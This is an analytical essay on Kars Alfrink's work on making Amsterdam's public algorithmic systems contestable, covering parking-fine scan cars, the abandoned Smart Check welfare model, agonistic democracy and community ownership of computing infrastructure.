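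Later evidence from other cities supports the case for the fourth loop. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that some errors recurred unchanged for several years despite repeated objections, and it advised municipalities to make learning from complaints a standard part of their work. A version of the fifth loop also appeared, but it ran through a regulator and the press. Schilder (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*, asked Dutch ministers whether half a million wrongful fines pointed to a structural problem.

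### Who complains and who can change the system

Feeding complaints back into a system can make it less fair. Officials told Alfrink and colleagues about "reporting inequality", in which people in affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and so get better service. The rubbish-detecting car was partly meant to correct this, since its camera would find rubbish where nobody complained. If the city then changed the car's routes to suit the people who objected to them, the inequality might return. Some officials replied that a change prompted by one complaint can still benefit most people, and many thought staff should interpret and weigh the feedback they receive.

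That helps only if staff also know about the people who stay silent. The fourth and fifth loops, as Alfrink and colleagues draw them, depend on appeals, so they have the same bias. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests also checking a sample of the fines that nobody contested. This would show the city whether some groups accept wrongful fines more often than others.

A city may also learn what is wrong and be unable to fix it. In Almere, according to its scan-car entry in the Algorithm Register, the suppliers own the algorithms and the municipality has no "substantive knowledge of how the algorithms work". Amsterdam's officials said their contracts typically ran for three years, and they sometimes had to wait for the next one to demand more transparency. Alfrink and colleagues therefore want contracts that set requirements for responsible AI and allow changes partway through. Such contracts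 would probably cost more, but a city that cannot change its own system can offer citizens little beyond individual refunds.

In the Delft thesis *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, Nouws (2026) argues that citizens end up trapped in digital bureaucracies partly because of how public organisations design these systems. Civil servants shape them without thinking of themselves as designers. Nouws proposes four principles for changing the institutions involved: a designer responsible for the system as a whole, a specification covering its social and technical parts, room for reflection and learning, and checks and balances. Alfrink's loops need something like this, because the policy department, the developers and the supplier can easily pass a complaint about a software rule back and forth unless somebody is responsible for all three.

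### A conversation before court

Amsterdam's officials said individual grievances can escalate through several stages. A civil servant handles a complaint, an internal committee handles an objection, an ombudsperson may step in, and finally a judge hears an appeal. The officials admitted that the procedures could be costly and stressful, relied heavily on paper post and made people feel like offenders.

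Alfrink and colleagues found the best opportunities for a real exchange at the first and last stages of a dispute, on the city's central phone line and in court. They want more dialogue at the stages in between, through new ways of resolving disputes that would supplement the formal procedures. The city's lawyers already phoned people who had started an appeal, to hear them out, look for alternatives and offer them the chance to withdraw. Such a call can spare somebody a court case, but it can also hide a systemic fault unless the city records why the person was unhappy.

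The second proposal is to build appeals into the system. The parking website does this by linking an objection to the photographs behind the fine. For other decisions, officials, one of whom called judicial review the "finishing touch", wanted case files to include the relevant data and algorithms so that a judge could examine how the system had influenced the outcome.

Officials warned that talking to everybody in person would often take too much labour. Amsterdam's drivers file roughly 130,000 objections to parking fines a year. A ten-minute call about each would take about 22,000 hours, or the working year of some 14 full-time staff, not counting time spent on the files themselves. That is expensive but not absurd for a system that issues over 700,000 fines. Removing a common cause of objections would be cheaper, which is another argument for the fourth loop.

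### The test of Smart Check

Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model, Smart Check, is a harder case. Alfrink and colleagues do not discuss it by name, so the following applies their ideas to it. The model flagged benefit applications for further investigation. As Lighthouse Reports explains, it did not automatically reject anyone, but investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. The city chose a type of model designed to be explainable. It also carried out privacy and human rights assessments, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry.

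None of this settled whether the city should screen applicants this way at all. Alfrink and colleagues mention that a council representing welfare clients advised against a plan to use AI to evaluate benefit applications. They do not name the system, but the description fits Smart Check. At least one official who had worked on the plan felt that the council had not fully understood it, despite considerable effort to explain it. That may be true, but an official who treats an objection as a misunderstanding will respond with more explanation, which does not help people who understand the plan and reject it.

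In the model's terms, the city had opened the second loop to a dispute that seems to have belonged in the third. The first loop was little help because a flag was not a decision that an applicant could appeal. Work on Smart Check continued, and the Pulitzer Center reports that in February 2023 the plan to assess every applicant still alarmed Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate informally advising the city.

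The city abandoned Smart Check later that year because a live trial had shown new biases. This reflects well on Amsterdam's pilots, which Alfrink and colleagues praise for their unusual care, and Alfrink considers testing part of contestability. But the clients' council had failed to stop the model, and if it had passed the trial, the city could have gone ahead without ever answering the council's objection.

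## Democratic politics against rule by experts

Alfrink thinks lasting objections, like that of the clients' council, are a normal part of democracy rather than a failure of communication. He wants governments to design AI systems on that assumption.

### Why he plans for disagreement

The idea comes from agonistic pluralism, a theory of democracy that the Belgian political philosopher Chantal Mouffe has developed since the 1990s and that takes its name from *agōn*, the Greek word for a contest. As Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Mouffe holds that values in a free society will always conflict and that no arrangement can accommodate them all. Efforts to reach consensus tend to hide some people's objections, so democracies need places where those who lost an argument can reopen it. Mouffe wants opponents to treat each other as legitimate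 adversaries, who fight over what the government should do but accept each other's right to take part.

On this view, the rules inside a parking system or a fraud model are a truce between people with different interests. Alfrink and colleagues describe properly agonistic algorithmic decision-making as "a provisional and temporary stabilization of power". People should be able to demand that a system assess them differently, or refuse assessment altogether.

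Alfrink's other reason is that governments are bad at foreseeing what a system will do. Amsterdam, for example, was late to add a human check on parking fines. When he advises governments to avoid technologies that are expensive to change, Alfrink refers to David Collingridge's dilemma of control. A new technology is easy to change while its effects are still unknown, but difficult to change by the time they are clear.

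In one of the propositions accompanying his thesis, Alfrink goes much further and calls efforts to get better at predicting AI's social consequences "ineffectual and unproductive". He can hardly mean this literally, since in his own framework he asks organisations to anticipate harms before they build anything. A more defensible claim is that some consequences will go unpredicted, so a city should keep enough money and freedom to correct them.

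Agreeing on a design in advance settles less than it seems to if values conflict and forecasts fail. Alfrink therefore asks the people involved to agree on how they will handle disputes, rather than on every feature or decision. He warns that developers may build carelessly and leave the disputes procedure to catch their mistakes, so the procedure must hold them to account for the choices that caused the dispute. This is sensible, but a department that runs both the system and the disputes procedure has little reason to impose this condition on itself.

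### The Arena, the Black Box and the Sovereign

Alfrink noticed that designers who used his framework produced solutions that "did not feel quite right", mainly because they drifted from contestability back to transparency. He decided the designers needed a guiding idea as well as a list of features. His model was the "generative metaphor" of Donald Schön, a theorist of design and planning, who argued that the way people picture a social problem shapes the solutions they consider.

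Alfrink pictures a public AI system as an Agonistic Arena, where people with opposing interests argue about how the system should work and about individual decisions. The system's operators expect to make mistakes, watch for them and keep their choices reversible.

To test the metaphor, Alfrink and colleagues put it into an infographic and ran five workshops with 18 designers from Dutch agencies, who had between one and 35 years of experience. On average, the designers rated their knowledge of the public sector higher than their knowledge of designing for AI. They were asked to use the infographic to make Amsterdam's holiday-rental model more contestable, and they produced ten concept designs. Alfrink then coded transcripts of their spoken explanations and grouped the ideas into mechanisms. He traced four of the nine main mechanisms to the Arena. The other five seemed to him to express two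 rival metaphors, which he called the Black Box and the Sovereign.

| Metaphor | The problem with public AI | The remedy | Mechanisms in the designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | People have too few chances to argue with those who run the system | Disputes that can change decisions and rules | Ways to correct scores and data; requests for human intervention; penalties that fit the circumstances; safeguards against biased reports |
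| Black Box | The system is secret or hard to understand | More information | Explanations; notifications at each stage; public dashboards and similar tools |
| Sovereign | People cannot coordinate for the common good by themselves | A benevolent machine that coordinates them | Yearly risk assessments of all citizens; incentives for socially useful rentals |

The Sovereign shows how a helpful idea can turn authoritarian. Two designs included a yearly assessment, which would send every citizen the data the city had collected on them, a provisional risk score, the reasons for the current policy and the political parties' opinions of it. One designer defended this by arguing that many people break the rental rules without knowing it. Alfrink objects that nobody could escape the calculation. Citizens could still argue about the policy at election time, but no longer about how the city carried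 it out. One of these two designs was also the only one to give the public a substantial role in building the system. Alfrink sees such combinations as a sign that people, even designers who want to help citizens, can hold contradictory political beliefs.

Alfrink and colleagues take the four mechanisms out of nine as a sign that the Arena is a useful metaphor. This is weak evidence, because all the designers had the infographic and there was no comparison group to show what difference it made. Alfrink was also assessing an idea he favoured, and some participants were former collaborators, as he and his colleagues acknowledge.

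Some of the classifications are debatable too. Alfrink assigns notifications to the Black Box because they lack a two-way exchange. But one design looks a lot like an arena, because a resident who learned that somebody had reported her could dispute the report or offer to make amends, and the case would end if the person who reported her was satisfied.

The designers' omissions may be more revealing than what they included. The infographic also showed citizens taking part in policy-making, but only two of the ten designs touched on this, both briefly. The designers mostly improved notices, dashboards and appeals.

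### His case against technocracy

Alfrink connects the metaphors to a distinction the political writer Alex Hochuli and colleagues draw between politics, "post-politics" and "antipolitics". The Black Box is post-political because it implies that better information would settle disputes about public AI. The Sovereign is antipolitical because it replaces democratic argument with the authority of a machine. The Arena is an attempt to bring politics back.

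Alfrink thinks most public AI today belongs to post-politics, which he associates with technocracy, or rule by experts who treat political choices as technical problems. The holiday-rental model can illustrate this. A data scientist can estimate how many innocent households inspectors would visit at each risk threshold. But choosing the threshold means deciding how much intrusion is acceptable for the sake of more housing, and a data scientist has no special authority to make that decision.

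In his concluding remarks, Alfrink criticises his own profession, himself included. Design ethics has received a lot of attention since the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, but he thinks designers still seldom ask who does what to whom, and for whose benefit. They tend to assume that disagreements come from conflicting values and call for rational discussion, which can lead them to overlook conflicts of interest. A landlord and a tenant may both want a liveable neighbourhood and still be on opposite sides, because the landlord earns money from tourists. Following the philosopher Raymond Geuss, Alfrink wants designers to engage with "real politics" and recognise that they hold political positions themselves.

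The criticism does apply to the infographic. In another of his propositions, Alfrink advises against imposing a framework of values on disputes about AI from the start, and recommends observing existing conflicts closely. But the infographic gives designers Mouffe's theory before they have met anyone in conflict with the city.

### Distrusting governments and strengthening councils

Dutch doctoral candidates traditionally add a list of propositions to their thesis for examiners to dispute at the defence. A note on Alfrink's list calls its ten propositions "opposable and defendable". The first is that governments "cannot be trusted" around AI, and the third is that the most responsible way to govern AI is "through democracy itself". Alfrink marks only two as coming from the dissertation: that transparency is insufficient for understanding AI systems, and that disputes can help to improve them.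 He was prepared to defend the other eight, but his research did not establish them.

The first proposition is in tension with Alfrink's 2023 opinion piece, where he presented contestability as a way to make government AI trustworthy. It also seems to undercut his call to strengthen elected councils, which are part of the government. His second proposition, that distrust of AI is productive, resolves some of this tension, because people who distrust a system will check it, and a system that passes their checks deserves more trust.

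In a Dutch city, the executive runs the administration and the council supervises the executive, so distrust of the executive is a reason to strengthen the council. Alfrink wants councillors to scrutinise how the executive uses AI, and he wants the government to invest in the knowledge, time and resources they need to do this.

Some of the tension remains, because the parties with a majority on the council normally support the executive, and the council may have made the rule that people object to. A courier from another town who keeps getting parking fines in Amsterdam also has no vote there.

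Alfrink still prefers this to relying on direct participation alone, because participation exercises leave many people out and can easily be co-opted by powerful organisations. He thinks researchers overlook elected bodies because they mostly write about private platforms or about countries where representative democracy has badly eroded, or because they distrust institutions. He also worries that participation can be arbitrary. Participants might approve a system that treats others unfairly, so he argues that even democratic choices should have moral limits. He suggests "people's councils" as a further option, but does not explain who would sit on them or what they could decide.

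The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich is more sceptical of participation. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he argues that involving more people in more decisions about AI duplicates existing institutions, uses a lot of resources in ways that create injustice, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administration and the executive more democratic. Alfrink cites him in support of the view that democracy requires people to deliberate over justifications as well as participate, but does not answer his objections one by one.

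Much of Alfrink's position survives these objections, because he too wants to work through existing institutions. The objection about resources is harder to answer. The five loops model gives citizens several ways to take part, but people with time to spare are likely to use them most, as with the complaints about stray rubbish. Alfrink's best answer is that the cost of proper routes for dispute can limit automation, because the city should reconsider using an AI system if those routes would cost more than the system saves.

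### Reasoned agreement and expert regulators

Deliberative democrats, many of whom follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, would question Alfrink's choice of theory. They think a decision is legitimate if the people it affects could accept it after a free and equal exchange of reasons. Alfrink replies that this ideal neglects power, because in practice people are not free and equal. That is true of a benefit claimant facing an investigator who can demand her bank statements. But a deliberative democrat could take this inequality as a reason to make the exchange fairer, for example by giving the claimant a lawyer.

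Agonistic pluralism is more useful for keeping disputes open than for settling them. The city eventually has to collect a fine or cancel it, and the driver wants the right decision as well as a chance to argue. Alfrink's practical proposals also depend on reasons, because he wants officials to justify decisions, citizens to answer, and both sides to accept the procedure. Without some shared idea of what counts as a good reason, an official could listen politely and repeat the decision. In practice, he is closer to the deliberative democrats than his theory suggests. Mouffe's main contribution is the warning that even a fair discussion produces losers, who should be able to raise the matter again.

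The case for expert regulators is harder to answer. A citizen sees only her own fine and a councillor has dozens of other matters to deal with, so it took the Dutch data protection authority to estimate how many scan-car fines were unjustified. Unelected bodies can also protect people whom the majority ignores, as the judges in The Hague did when they stopped the SyRI system.

Alfrink leaves room for such experts, since his framework includes certification and independent audits. He objects to experts deciding what the government should aim for. A regulator can count wrongful fines, for instance, but elected politicians should decide whether strict parking enforcement is worth the remaining errors. In his concluding chapter, he does not say who should prevail if a council wants a system that a regulator considers harmful. The moral limits he places on democratic choices suggest that the regulator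 should, at least when people's rights are at stake.

### From city systems to computing infrastructure

Regulators and councils may struggle to influence the companies that supply the technology. At the end of the thesis, Alfrink observed that the dominant ways of building AI require computing power and data storage that only a handful of corporations have, and rely on badly treated workers in poorer countries. He called for methods that use fewer resources and exploit people less, so that workers and citizens could have more control. By October 2024 he was giving a talk called "Towards a realist AI design practice?", according to *Presentations*, a list of his talks.

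The preprint *People's Compute* turned these concerns into a research agenda that shifts focus from applications to the infrastructure that determines which applications are possible, from individuals to collectives, and from ideals to actual power relations. Alfrink presented the agenda at Goldsmiths in London in September 2025. An attendee's account on hidde.blog describes a proposal to give communities more ownership of AI infrastructure, so that Big Tech does not keep all the control.

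In the preprint, Alfrink wants designers to work inside communities as "embedded accomplices" who help them build the capacity to determine their own technology. This follows from his earlier view that designers are never politically neutral. He presents the agenda as an alternative to "neoliberal technocracy" and "populist anti-politics", which resemble what he had criticised in the Black Box and the Sovereign.

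Despite this shift, Alfrink still wants to protect individuals. In his 2025 essay on autonomy, he complains that the usual approaches focus on individuals, assume that autonomy means the same everywhere and can let the majority's idea of it dominate. But only one of his seven design principles is specifically about collective autonomy. Others call for human override, information about how a system operates and interfaces that do not manipulate people, which would all fit his earlier work.

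In March 2026, the data protection authority hosted Alfrink's talk on autonomy as a "political project". In the version on Leapfroglog, he asks how design can secure people's autonomy as AI spreads. If that autonomy depends on who controls the technology, protecting it means changing who has power, which an ethics checklist cannot do. Two days after the talk, he helped run a workshop in Utrecht on community computing.

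The new agenda fits his Amsterdam cases only loosely. An ordinary computer could run the charge point's rules or the holiday-rental model, so the contract with the supplier matters more than who owns the data centres. The argument is stronger for large language models, which few cities could afford to build themselves.

Community ownership also brings back the problems that led Alfrink to prefer elected councils. Running computing infrastructure takes far more time and money than filing an appeal, so Himmelreich's point about resources applies even more strongly. Somebody has to decide who belongs to the community and what happens when it disagrees with the elected council.

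Groups may have an easier way to dispute AI without owning it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, sketch ways to build "public contestability" into AI governance, and accept that the right mechanism will depend on the system and its context. This could fill a gap in the five loops model, where the routes that reveal patterns begin with individual decisions and appeals. The groups that defeated SyRI had to go to court to get an answer. A public right to challenge a system could let a clients' council or a civil society group demand one before anyone is fined or loses a benefit.
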